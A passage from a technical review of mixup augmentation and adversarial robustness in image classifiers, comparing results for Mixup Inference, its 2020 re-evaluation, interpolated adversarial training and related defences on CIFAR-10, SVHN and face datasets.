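| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 70.7% | 58.9% | 3.7% | 0% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 84.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% | 0% |

Mixup lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 to 11.8 points at a budget of 0.0005. At 0.0025, AutoAttack fooled the mixup networks on every image, while the ordinary networks still got between 4% and 26% right. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, even the larger budget is less than one of the 255 steps between pixel levels. Such small changes can work because these images have 150,528 values each, compared with 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Changing all of them by 0.0025 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of almost 1.

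Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the loss of robustness. With DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, mixup raised clean accuracy from 97.1% to 97.8%, yet robust accuracy at 0.0005 fell by 8.7 points. Vanishing gradients could make the ordinary networks look more robust than they are, but AutoAttack guards against this, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

At the smallest budget, 0.00001, the ordinary DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub had a robust accuracy of 98.9%, which is higher than its clean accuracy. This can't happen on a single set of images, so the researchers must have measured the two accuracies on different sets. The comparison between ordinary training and mixup is still fair if both models were tested on the same attacked images.

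One possible cause is mixup's effect on the hidden representations. Zhang, Lan and colleagues calculated cosine distances in the last hidden layer of ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. Mixup raised the average distance between images of the same person from 0.10 to 0.20 and reduced the distance between different people from 0.48 to 0.37. With classes more spread out and closer together, an attacker may have less distance to cover, although distances in a hidden layer don't translate directly into distances at the input.

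The researchers consider the loss of robustness small compared with the gain in privacy. On the same network, mixup cut the success rate of one inversion attack from 86% to 11%. A competing defence was less effective against inversion and reduced robust accuracy at 0.0005 to zero in all four settings.

It is unclear how far the result applies to other uses of mixup. Zhang, Lan and colleagues did not test hidden-layer mixing, and they chose a high mixing strength for its effect on inversion. Their datasets also have hundreds of very similar classes. On CIFAR-10, which has few, distinct classes, input mixing at α = 1 gave very slightly higher accuracy under PGD than ordinary training.

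## Mixing at test time

In all the tests so far, the network classified the attacked image directly. In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) proposed mixing at test time as well. Their method averages the input with randomly chosen clean images, runs the network on each mixture and averages the outputs. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to raise their best network's accuracy under attack by about 21 points. In 2020, another group attacked the network and the mixing together, and almost all of that gain disappeared.

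### The argument for averaging

To classify an input $x$, the method draws $K$ clean images $s_1, \dots, s_K$ and computes

$$F_{\text{MI}}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} F\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, s_k\big).$$

At test time the mixing weight $\lambda$ is fixed, usually at 0.5 or 0.6. Each prediction takes $K$ runs of the network instead of one, and $K$ was between 5 and 30 in the published tests.

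Suppose the input is a clean image $x_0$ plus an attacker's perturbation $\delta$. Pang and colleagues split the network's output into a part $H$ that responds to the clean image and a part $G$ that the perturbation adds:

$$F(x_0 + \delta) = H(x_0) + G(\delta;\, x_0).$$

If mixup training has worked perfectly, $H$ is linear between clean images. The output for a mixture with the clean image $s$ is then

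$$\lambda H(x_0) + (1-\lambda) H(s) + G\big(\lambda\delta;\; \lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)s\big).$$

Mixing changes the last term in two ways. The perturbation shrinks from $\delta$ to $\lambda\delta$, which Pang and colleagues call perturbation shrinkage. It also acts on a different image from the one the attacker designed it for, which they call input transfer. They hoped these changes would remove most of the perturbation's effect while the linear part still favoured the correct class.

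### Two ways to choose the clean images

Of the two variants, predicted-label mixing (MI-PL) draws the clean images from the class that the network predicts for the unmixed input, while other-label mixing (MI-OL) draws them from all the other classes.

Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image of a cat makes the network predict 90% dog and 10% cat, so the perturbation has moved 90 points of probability from cat to dog. Let $\lambda$ be 0.6, and assume that the network responds to clean mixtures exactly as mixup training intends. With predicted-label mixing, every partner is a dog. If the perturbation still moves a probability of $g$ from cat to dog in the mixtures, the averaged output is $0.6 - g$ for cat and $0.4 + g$ for dog. With other-label mixing, one partner in nine is a cat and none is a dog, so the averaged output is $0.6 + 0.4/9 - g$, or about $0.644 - g$, for cat and $g$ for dog.

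| Situation | Predicted-label: cat | Predicted-label: dog | Other-label: cat | Other-label: dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with no attack | 100% | 0% | 60% | 4% |
| Attack loses all its effect | 60% | 40% | 64% | 0% |
| Attack still moves 20 points | 40% | 60% | 44% | 20% |
| Attack's effect shrinks only in proportion to λ | 6% | 94% | 10% | 54% |

Other-label mixing corrects the prediction as long as the attack moves less than about 32 points, compared with 10 points for predicted-label mixing. Predicted-label mixing is more useful as a detector, because it leaves the confidence on a clean image almost unchanged but lowers it on an attacked image, provided the attack loses enough of its effect. Pang and colleagues also combined the two, using predicted-label mixing to flag suspicious inputs and then applying other-label mixing to those inputs.

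The last row of the table shows that perturbation shrinkage alone is not enough to defeat the attack. Averaging scales down the evidence for the correct class by the same factor as the perturbation, so if the attack's effect shrinks only in proportion to $\lambda$, the wrong class still scores higher. The method therefore relies mainly on input transfer. The network has to be nearly linear between clean images but very non-linear in its response to the perturbation, so that an attack that works on the original image fails on the mixtures. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks fall short of the ideal linearity.

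### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested the method on 50-layer networks against PGD with 200 steps and the standard budget of 8/255. They trained one network with mixup alone at α = 1 and the other with interpolated adversarial training, which also uses adversarial examples. In these tests the attacker did not know about the test-time mixing and attacked only the underlying network.

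| CIFAR-10 network | Test-time mixing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | None | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| Mixup | Other-label | 83.9% | 18.3% |
| Mixup | Combined | 82.9% | 30.7% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | None | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | Other-label | 84.2% | 63.3% |

They report gains on CIFAR-100 as well.

Even these results give little support for using input transfer in a network trained with mixup alone. Pang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for that network, so mixing halved every perturbation and moved it to a different image. Although the attack was not designed to withstand mixing, it still reduced accuracy from 83.9% to 18.3%. Most of the adversarial examples still fooled the network after mixing.

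The network with interpolated adversarial training did much better, but the test was in effect a transfer attack from the plain network to the network with mixing. A real attacker might know about the mixing, so Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. Accuracy with other-label mixing fell to about 57%, still about 15 points higher than that of the network without it.

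### The 2020 re-evaluation

Mixup Inference was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020. They chose it partly because it mixes an input with distant images, whereas most random defences make smaller changes. They used the released code, the same budget and the network trained with interpolated adversarial training. They tested only other-label mixing, as the defence's inventors had suggested.

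| Test of the same CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No test-time mixing | 42.5% |
| Other-label mixing, attacker unaware of it | 63.4% |
| Other-label mixing, original adaptive attack | about 57% |
| Other-label mixing, attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9% |

The apparent gain of 21 points shrank to 1.4, while mixing lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Even the 1.4-point gain may not be real, because Tramèr and colleagues thought a longer attack would probably lower accuracy further. They did not run one because mixing made each attempt require a lot of computation.

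They had become suspicious because the original adaptive attack did little better than the attack that ignored the defence, when knowing how a defence works should usually help an attacker a great deal. They also found that the paper described the adaptive attack in two ways. The code used the weaker version, which was unlikely to work because it combined the results of several attacks that were each ineffective against the random mixing. The new attack was simpler and treated the mixing as part of the classifier throughout the search.

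Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences before publishing. All but one group, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Why averaging leaves adversarial examples in place

For any fixed set of clean images, the network and the averaging together form an ordinary classifier with its own decision boundary and adversarial examples. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, every mixture changes by $\lambda\delta$. A perturbation that pushes many of the mixtures towards the same wrong class will therefore make the averaged prediction wrong, and nothing in the method rules out such perturbations.

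Drawing new images for every prediction makes little difference. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that a defence with an enormous number of possible random outcomes is not necessarily much harder to attack. A perturbation that works on a moderate number of the outcomes often works on the rest too.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found a more general problem with defences that randomly transform the input. In their example, one-dimensional inputs come from two equally common classes, with normal distributions centred at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier checks whether the input is positive. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to each input before classification. The table gives the results of their formulas when the attacker can move the input by 0.5 and the added number has a standard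 deviation of 1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, original classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained on shifted inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained classifier, majority vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

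The random shift lowers accuracy under attack, measured as a share of all inputs. It seems to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, only because it causes errors on clean inputs and so leaves fewer correct predictions for the attacker to overturn. Retraining and voting restore the lost accuracy, after which the defended classifier is identical to the undefended one. Gao and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the protection strictly decreases as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the random shifts.

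Mixup Inference faces a similar trade-off. A network trained with mixup does not learn to ignore the mixing, but it does learn to respond in proportion to it. If it responded this way to every input, including attacked ones, the averaged output would be

$$\lambda F(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{F}(s),$$

where $\bar{F}(s)$ is the average output for the clean images. The second term is the same for every input with the same predicted label. It gives other-label mixing a slight bias against the predicted class, but otherwise the classes keep the order they had without mixing. The better mixup training achieves its stated goal, the less mixing at test time can change.

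### Randomness, averaging and guarantees

Averaging can help in some defences, but the randomness itself seems to contribute little. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three random defences deterministic by using the same random numbers for every prediction. One was randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, the random and deterministic versions were equally robust to PGD.

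The result was less clear for a defence that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between only three fixed patterns brought it back to 88%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal. Some of the 21-point difference may arise because the attack works poorly when the noise pattern changes.

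Randomness can also help an attacker who can try more than once. If a random classifier gets an attacked image right 95% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time. Mixup Inference shares the random classifier's weakness if it draws new clean images for each prediction.

Randomised smoothing is the main exception to the poor record of random defences, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Adding Gaussian noise to an input produces a distribution of possible inputs, and a small perturbation leaves the old and new distributions overlapping so much that the vote can't change by more than a known amount. Mixup Inference draws from a finite set of images, so its mixtures are isolated points. Even a tiny perturbation shifts every point, and the new set generally has no points in common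 with the old one. The overlap argument therefore gives no guarantee, since the network could in principle respond differently at every new point.

Random defences may still help against weaker attackers. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues note that randomness makes black-box attacks harder, especially when the attacker can submit only a few inputs. They found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attackers.

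### Later test-time defences

Mixup Inference does not appear on RobustBench, which excludes random defences because standard attacks may not measure them correctly. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) studied nine defences that optimise the input or the network during prediction. Five started from an already robust network. Four of them made it weaker, and the fifth did not improve it. The defence most like Mixup Inference combines each input with other images. Its reported accuracy was 63.8%, but it scored 58.4% in the new tests, compared with 59.4% for the underlying network. It also took about 400 times as long to make a prediction.

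A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines predictions from several hidden layers for noisy copies of the input at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 11% under attacks designed for the defence. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. They blame gradient masking caused by the random noise and the way the defence combines predictions. (An earlier version of their own evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations larger than the budget, so attacks need checking too.)

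*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is more careful, claiming robustness only against black-box transfer attacks. Its method, SAFER, averages predictions over random alterations of the input and protects well against transferred adversarial examples. Under an attack that took the alterations into account, three ways of combining the predictions performed almost identically. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the random alterations themselves.

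### What the failure leaves open

The 2020 result is strong evidence against other-label mixing as a defence, at least on the one network tested. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the predicted-label or combined versions, or a network trained with mixup alone, but there is little reason to expect these to do better. On a network trained with mixup alone, the combined version reached only 30.7% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the test-time mixing, compared with 3.1% for the same network without it.

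The re-evaluation leaves open whether mixing is useful during training. The network with interpolated adversarial training had 42.5% accuracy under PGD before any test-time mixing, and the new attack removed only the accuracy that test-time mixing had seemed to add. Tramèr and colleagues also stress that they are not claiming the techniques behind the thirteen defences have no merit. Their experiment used a single trained network, so it can't show how much of the 42.5% came from mixing during training and how much from adversarial examples. That would require comparing adversarially trained networks that differ only in whether they use mixing.

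## Mixing combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training protects a network against strong attacks but lowers its clean accuracy. Mixing raises clean accuracy, though it gives almost no protection on its own. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) combined the two and reported that mixing recovered about three quarters of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, without reducing robustness. Later tests with stronger attacks found that robustness did fall, by a very large amount in one wide network. Mixing has been more successful at reducing overfitting in adversarial training, where CutMix works better than mixup.

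### The algorithm

Each training step has four parts:

1. Mix pairs of clean examples and their labels, and compute the loss on the mixtures.
2. Attack the original, unmixed images with seven-step PGD, using each image's own label.
3. Mix pairs of the resulting adversarial examples and their labels, and compute the loss on these mixtures.
4. Average the two losses and update the network's weights.

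If $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that PGD finds for image $x_i$, the second loss is the average over pairs of

$$\ell\big(f(\lambda (x_i + \delta_i) + (1-\lambda)(x_j + \delta_j)),\; \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j\big).$$

Lamb and colleagues applied the mixing either at the input, with α = 1, or at a randomly chosen layer (the input or the output of one of the first two blocks), with α = 2. Their comparison network also trained on clean and adversarial examples in equal parts, so it differed only in the mixing.

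### The original results

The table shows accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255. Without adversarial training, the wide network had a clean accuracy of 95.6% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and network | Mixing | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | None | 87.7% | 49.0% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Input | 93.6% | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Hidden-layer | 93.5% | 49.9% | 44.8% |
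| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | None | 85.9% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | Input | 89.9% | 44.6% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | Hidden-layer | 89.7% | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| SVHN, wide | None | 93.9% | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| SVHN, wide | Input | 96.5% | 54.3% | 41.6% |
| SVHN, wide | Hidden-layer | 96.6% | 57.4% | 47.2% |
| SVHN, 18-layer | None | 94.7% | 53.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN, 18-layer | Input | 96.4% | 52.3% | 45.4% |
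| SVHN, 18-layer | Hidden-layer | 96.4% | 53.4% | 45.9% |

Mixing raised clean accuracy in every setting, by up to 5.9 points. It made little difference to accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, except that input mixing lowered the wide SVHN network's accuracy by almost 5 points. When trained with input mixing but no adversarial examples, the wide CIFAR-10 network had 0.7% accuracy under the same attack, so nearly all the robustness came from the adversarial examples.

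In three of the four settings, the networks with mixing lost more accuracy than the network without it when the attack increased from 7 to 20 steps (last two columns). On SVHN, the wide network lost 12.7 points with input mixing and 6.5 without mixing. A longer attack might therefore have widened the gap.

Lamb and colleagues did run longer attacks, but only on the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network and with a budget of 5/255:

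| PGD steps | No mixing | Input mixing | Hidden-layer mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.7% | 58.7% | 59.3% |
| 20 | 56.3% | 55.0% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 56.2% | 54.6% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 56.2% | 54.4% | 56.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed after 100 steps, so the attack had probably converged. Under 20 steps, input mixing raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.4% at 2/255 but lowered it from 25.3% to 21.5% at 10/255. These effects nearly cancel at 5/255, so accuracy at that budget understates the difference between the methods.

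The checks for gradient masking also used only the 18-layer network. It passed because white-box attacks lowered its accuracy more than transferred attacks did, and attacks with a perturbation budget of 50/255 reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Why clean accuracy improves

One explanation, from Lamb and colleagues, is that adversarial training spreads out the hidden representations of each class and mixing counteracts this. They trained small networks on MNIST and divided the sum of each class's singular values by the largest one, which gives a rough count of the directions in which the class varies. This ratio, averaged over the ten digits, was 3.3 with ordinary training, 2.4 with hidden-layer mixing and 5.4 with PGD adversarial training.

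In another experiment, a small classifier was trained to predict random labels from the frozen representations of several trained networks. It reached 92% accuracy when the networks had ordinary training and 97% when they had adversarial training, but only 71% when the adversarial training included hidden-layer mixing. Representations learned with mixing apparently kept less of the detail that distinguishes one image from another.

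Flattening probably doesn't fully explain the recovery in clean accuracy. Input mixing flattened classes much less than hidden-layer mixing did in the MNIST experiments by Verma and colleagues, but it recovered just as much clean accuracy here.

### The 2019 re-implementation

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, objected that 20 steps of PGD were too few and tested their own implementation of the method with up to 1,000. They compared it with their rival method, which gives each training image its own perturbation budget. The budget shrinks if PGD fools the network within it and grows if PGD fails. Images close to the decision boundary therefore get small budgets, which should do less damage to clean accuracy.

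| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer | Adversarial only | 83.2% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% |
| 18-layer | With mixing | 89.5% | 42.6% | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 18-layer | Per-image budgets | 87.3% | 43.1% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Wide 32-layer | Adversarial only | 86.9% | 46.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Wide 32-layer | With mixing | 92.6% | 45.0% | 36.6% | 36.4% |
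| Wide 32-layer | Per-image budgets | 90.7% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

On the wide network, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 1,000 lowered the mixing method's robust accuracy by 8.6 points and the rival method's by 2.0. The mixing method's clean accuracy was 1.9 points higher than the rival's. However, Balaji and colleagues report the rival's clean accuracy as 91.3% in another table with the same robust accuracies, which would reduce the lead to 1.2 points.

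These results seem to contradict the original 1,000-step test, but the two setups were quite different:

| | Original 1,000-step test | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 5/255 | 8/255 |
| Network | 18-layer | 18-layer and wide 32-layer |
| Start of the attack | The clean image | Random points, with two restarts |
| PGD steps during training | 7 | 10 |

On the 18-layer network, the two groups' results for mixing agree closely. At 8/255, Lamb and colleagues measured 38.4% accuracy under a 20-step attack, and Balaji and colleagues measured 38.5% under a 1,000-step attack. Their results without mixing differ more, at 39.0% and 42.4% respectively. This is probably because Lamb and colleagues trained that network partly on clean images, which usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness, while Balaji and colleagues used only adversarial examples.

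The disagreement over wide networks is harder to settle. The original test stopped at 20 steps, where accuracy was 45.1%, whereas the accuracy of the second group's network fell from 45.0% at 10 steps to 36.6% at 100. The original network's accuracy would quite possibly also have fallen by 100 steps. The second group does not state the mixing strength or whether it kept the loss on clean mixtures, so its network may also have differed from the original.

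### AutoAttack on the same method

Two later studies used AutoAttack to test Interpolated Adversarial Training as a baseline for their own methods. They are *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The table compares all four groups' results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each arrow goes from adversarial training without mixing to adversarial training with it.

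| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, PGD with 20 steps | 18-layer | 85.9% → 89.9% | 39.0% → 38.4% |
| Re-implementation, PGD with 1,000 steps | 18-layer | 83.2% → 89.5% | 42.4% → 38.5% |
| Joint-space study, AutoAttack | 18-layer | 84.2% → 86.5% | 44.7% → 41.3% |
| Guided-interpolation study, AutoAttack | 18-layer | 81.7% → 90.6% | 47.3% → 36.4% |
| Original, PGD with 20 steps | Wide | 87.7% → 93.6% | 45.1% → 45.1% |
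| Re-implementation, PGD with 1,000 steps | Wide | 86.9% → 92.6% | 44.8% → 36.4% |
| Guided-interpolation study, AutoAttack | Wide | 86.7% → 95.8% | 51.0% → 11.5% |

The method lowered robust accuracy in every independent test. Some of this drop may come from computing half the training loss on clean examples rather than from mixing, because all three later groups compared the method with training on adversarial examples alone.

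The last row is the most worrying. That wide network had 50.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 49.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so either test alone would have made it look about as robust as ordinary adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 11.5%. These figures are for the best version of the network saved during training. By the end of training, its accuracy was 47.4% under PGD and only 3.9% under AutoAttack.

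A gap that large is strong evidence of gradient masking. The clean accuracy of 95.8% also suggests masking, since it is about what a wide network achieves without adversarial training. The network had probably learned to make PGD fail during training without becoming much more robust. The problem need not always be this severe, since the wide network that Balaji and colleagues trained kept 36% accuracy under a long attack. Still, it makes PGD results for this method on wide networks unreliable.

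On the 18-layer network, the method looks more like an ordinary trade-off. In the three independent tests, larger gains in clean accuracy came with larger losses of robustness. Adversarial training with a smaller budget is the simplest way to make that trade, but none of the four groups compared mixing with it.

### Attacking before or after mixing

Lau and colleagues trace the lost robustness to the order of the steps. PGD looks for the worst perturbation of each original image, but the network then trains on a mixture, whose perturbation is

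$$\lambda \delta_i + (1-\lambda)\delta_j.$$

A blend of $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, which were computed for the two images separately, is not guaranteed to be the worst perturbation for the mixed image. It is also smaller. If $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ each change every pixel value by the full budget, in unrelated directions, an equal blend cancels the change at about half of the values, and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation falls by about 30%. Mixing the images first and then attacking the mixture avoids both problems.

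Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021). They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and no loss term for clean examples, and tested them with a shortened version of AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
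| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Joint optimisation, fixed λ | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Joint optimisation, λ included | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Mixing before attacking beat the reverse order by 2.2 points under PGD but by only 0.5 under AutoAttack, and it lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. Neither order beat plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

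In the second row, attacking and then mixing did not raise clean accuracy, but Interpolated Adversarial Training, which uses the same order, raised it by several points in the original results. The main difference is that Interpolated Adversarial Training adds a loss term on clean mixtures, which probably accounts for most of its gain in clean accuracy and perhaps for much of its drop in robustness.

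### Optimising the mixture with PGD

The last two rows of the table show the method that Bunk and colleagues propose. It perturbs both original images, as Interpolated Adversarial Training does, but chooses perturbations that raise the loss on the mixture. In the full version, PGD also adjusts the mixing weight, within a range that keeps at least 65% of one image. The attack can then search along the line between the two images for the point where the network's prediction is furthest from the mixed label.

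With a fixed mixing weight, perturbing both images lets the attack search exactly the same region as attacking the mixture directly, although they argue that the region is larger. The combined perturbation $\lambda\delta_i + (1-\lambda)\delta_j$ stays within the budget at every pixel, and setting $\delta_i = \delta_j$ produces every perturbation that the budget allows. The two attacks also take nearly the same PGD steps, because the gradients for $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ have the same signs. The 1.1-point advantage of the fixed-λ version under AutoAttack is therefore probably due to chance or to small differences in how the attacks start and stay within the budget.

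Adjusting the mixing weight enlarges the search. Compared with plain adversarial training, the full method raised accuracy by 4.2 points under PGD but 1.4 under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Accuracy under the complete AutoAttack was 48.6%, almost the same as under the short version, and its gradient-free attack found few new adversarial examples, so there is little sign of gradient masking. On a much larger 34-layer network, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.0% to 52.6%.

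The gain under PGD was similar on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.1%. But mixing before the attack already reached 28.5%, and there were no AutoAttack results for that dataset. Bunk and colleagues also tried mixing hidden representations instead of images, which changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

### Guided interpolation

Chen and colleagues observe that adversarial training gradually runs out of useful examples. They call a training example attackable if PGD can still make the network misclassify it. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the share of attackable examples dropped quickly once the learning rate fell, and robust accuracy on test images began to decline at about the same time.

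Their method creates more attackable examples by mixing:

1. During each pass through the data, record the training images that PGD manages to flip.
2. In the next pass, blend random pairs of these images in equal parts, with labels split 50–50.
3. Run PGD on the blends, and train on them alongside attacked versions of the original images.

About 90% of these blends were attackable, a much higher share than with ordinary mixup.

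The equal blend also addresses what they see as a flaw in mixup. Adversarial training tries to keep the prediction constant around each image, while mixup trains the network to change its prediction as soon as the input moves towards another image. They therefore argue that linear behaviour between classes harms robustness. Always using λ = 0.5 trains the network at the midpoint between two images but not between the midpoint and either image, so the network can keep its prediction steady near each image and then change it sharply. In their comparison, λ = 0.5 gave higher accuracy under PGD than random mixing weights.

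The two goals do conflict, but the direct effect of linear behaviour should be small. A perturbation of 8/255 can cover less than a tenth of the median distance that Hanselle and colleagues report between CIFAR-10 training images. If confidence fell in a straight line from 100% at one image to 0% at another, an attack moving along that line could lower it only to about 90%. The attack has to exploit other directions, which the argument does not cover. In Hanselle and colleagues' plots, applying ordinary mixup before the attack also gave higher accuracy under PGD than adversarial training without mixing. Linear behaviour may limit the benefit of mixing, but it did not cancel that benefit in this experiment.

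Guided interpolation improved accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 51.1% to 53.6% on an 18-layer network and from 53.7% to 55.9% on a wide one. Under AutoAttack, the gains were only 0.7 and 1.0 points, and clean accuracy barely changed. GAIRAT, another form of adversarial training, gives more weight to examples near the boundary. Adding guided interpolation to it raised accuracy by 8.3 points under PGD but 2.6 under AutoAttack. In each case, most of the apparent improvement was specific to PGD.

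### Perturbing a latent space as well as the pixels

An off-manifold attack adds a perturbation directly to the pixels, which usually looks like noise. An on-manifold attack changes an image's code in a generative model and turns the new code back into an image, so the result may differ in shape or style. Lau and colleagues combine the two. They use a normalising flow, a generative model $G$ that can convert any image into a code and back without loss. For a mixture $\tilde{x}$, the attack searches for the code change $\zeta$ and the pixel change $\delta$ that together raise the loss most:

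$$\hat{x} = G\big(G^{-1}(\tilde{x}) + \zeta\big) + \delta.$$

Mixing comes before the attack, so the perturbation is computed for the mixed image that the network trains on. The table shows what each part contributes for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, no mixing | 84.2% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Joint attack, no mixing | 82.8% | 53.2% | 47.5% |
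| Joint attack, then mix | 83.1% | 53.1% | 47.6% |
| Mix, then joint attack | 83.2% | 53.7% | 47.6% |

The joint attack accounts for nearly all of the 2.9-point gain under AutoAttack, and mixing adds about 0.1 points in either order. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images, scored 48.9%, higher than the full method.

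Part of the joint attack's advantage could come from its larger total budget. To check, the researchers doubled the budget of ordinary adversarial training to 16/255. This gave about the same accuracy under AutoAttack (47.3%) but reduced clean accuracy to 68.9%, so a larger budget doesn't explain the result. The term "on-manifold" is misleading here. A flow has a code for every possible image, including pure noise, so a small change to the code may not produce a natural image.

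Other methods mix the codes themselves. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (Mangla, Singh and colleagues, 2021) trains the classifier on images decoded from the average of two codes by a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model. The classifier never sees an adversarial example, although one version trains the autoencoder on them. For a 34-layer network, this raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (blurred, noisy or foggy, for example) from 74.7% with ordinary mixup to 82.6%. The loss was also closer to linear around test images, which the researchers took as a sign of adversarial robustness, but they did not report accuracy under attack.

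*Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (2023) mixes latent representations either by averaging them or by taking some entries from each. It reports robustness to both on- and off-manifold attacks that is competitive with leading mixup methods. Those methods do poorly under PGD, so they are an easy baseline to match.

### Changes that adversarial training did not cover

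Interpolated Adversarial Training does better than adversarial training without mixing against changes outside its training budget. Lau and colleagues tested both methods on three attacks unseen in training. Mixing raised accuracy from 45.2% to 59.1% under an attack that warps the image, from 26.7% to 31.2% under one based on JPEG compression, and from 18.8% to 23.0% under an ℓ2 attack.

The pattern is the same for common corruptions. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images that Mangla and colleagues used, a 34-layer network scored 73.1% with adversarial training and 81.1% with the interpolated version. Higher clean accuracy explains some of this gain, but clean accuracy rose by only 4 points, while accuracy on corrupted images rose by 8.

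*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) combines mixup, intended mainly to handle common corruptions, with a form of adversarial training intended to handle attacks.

### Mixing as a remedy for robust overfitting

In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy on attacked test images fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

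The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on a held-out set of attacked images. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%. Training with mixup at α = 1.4, the best value found, reached a peak of 53.7%, 0.4 points above the peak without mixup, but ended at 50.9%. Mixup reduced the decline but did not replace early stopping, and combining the two added little. The network still overfitted with weaker mixing and underfitted with stronger mixing.

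Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a way to get more out of mixing. During training, they kept a running average $\theta'$ of the network's weights $\theta$ and used the average for testing:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta.$$

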